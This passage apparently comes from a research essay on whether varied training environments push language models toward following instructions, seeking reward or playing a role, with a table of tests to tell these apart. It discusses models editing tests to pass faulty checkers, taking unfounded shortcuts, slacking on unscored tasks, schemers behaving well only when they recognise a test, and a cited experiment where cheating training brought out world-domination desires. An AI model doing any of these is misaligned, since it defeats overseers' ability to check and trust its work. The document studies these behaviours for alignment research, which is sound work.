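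These readings are easy to confuse because developers try to make the instructions and the checker agree. DeepSeek's system, for instance, revises its solution or the checker until the solution passes. If every checker rewarded exactly what the instructions specified, following instructions and seeking reward would earn the same score in every environment, so adding more varied environments would not select between them.

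Training with faulty checkers can favor cheating over honest attempts. Suppose 2% of environments let the model pass by editing the tests, and an honest attempt in those environments succeeds half the time. Cheating there raises the average success rate by one percentage point. But a narrow habit of editing tests whenever possible gains as much as a general aim of finding out what earns reward. The general aim has an advantage if the faults differ so much that separate habits would be hard to learn, which is again the argument that one general aim is more compact than many habits.

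### Observations that would tell them apart

The table gives rough expectations for cases in which the three readings predict different behaviour.

| Test | Follows instructions | Seeks reward | Plays a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forbids editing the tests, but doing so would earn full marks | Leaves the tests alone | Edits them if it expects to get away with it | Depends on whether the character would cheat |
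| An unfamiliar shortcut raises the score without doing the task | Ignores it | Takes it | Depends on the character |
| The model has good reason to think that nobody will score this task | Works as before | Makes less effort | Works as before if the character would |
| The task stays the same, but the setting suggests a different character | Changes little | Changes little | Changes a lot |

The unfamiliar shortcut is especially useful because it also distinguishes a general reward-seeker from a kludge tuned to the training environments. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that such a kludge is unlikely to pursue reward competently in new ways, whereas a capable reward-seeker would look for them. Seeing a model cheat is therefore not enough to conclude that it wants reward, though people often do.

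The test without scoring is less reliable. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* distinguishes models that pursue reward only in the current episode from those that pursue it for a broader self, such as every copy with the same parameters. The second kind might work hard on an unscored task to protect the rewards of other copies. A schemer could also behave well in any test it recognised as a test.

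Anthropic's *Persona selection model* reports an experiment relevant to the role-playing reading, in which training a model to cheat also brought out a desire for world domination. The desire disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training. Their explanation is that cheating on request doesn't imply a malicious character, just as playing a bully in a school play doesn't make a child a bully.

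The result shows that rewarding the same act can have different effects depending on its context, which is hard to explain if the model learns only to seek reward. The instruction-following reading can explain part of it, because training rewards obedience when the request is present but rewards ignoring what the user wants when it is absent. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the request the same and vary only what cheating implies about the character.

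Such comparisons are still uncommon. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most methods for studying personas describe behaviour in familiar conditions or explore it informally, rather than gathering evidence that distinguishes between competing motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that a model's motives may change when it reflects on them, or through contact with other AI systems after deployment. A test at the end of training could miss either kind of change.

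### Why the effect of variety remains uncertain

Human writing contains many examples of people making plans, using tools and persisting after setbacks. A language model can learn these patterns before it trains in any task environment. The larger model in Xi and colleagues' study scored 67 points in BabyAI before they trained it. If such a model plans well after further training, the training may have strengthened an existing ability rather than created one.

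The same problem affects the role-playing reading. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* compared the internal patterns that three models use for different characters. The main difference was how closely a character resembled the trained assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The researchers consider it possible that this difference already exists in models trained only to predict text. In that case, a model's consistent character across environments may owe a lot to the text it was trained to predict.

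Most tests of goal-directedness also put the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model pursues the goal it receives, so even a perfect score would not show that it has a fixed goal. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model could be pursuing two aims at once. They point out that developers may have trained some models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with taking many careful measurements.

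Zeng and colleagues' models come closest to differing only in the variety of their training environments. Each started from the same point and trained in the same way on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments. No one appears to have given a set of models like this the block-building tasks or the tests for different motives. Researchers could do so with environments that require several steps of action, some with faulty checkers. If variety selects for seeking reward, models trained on more environments should take unfamiliar shortcuts more often than equally skilled models trained on fewer.
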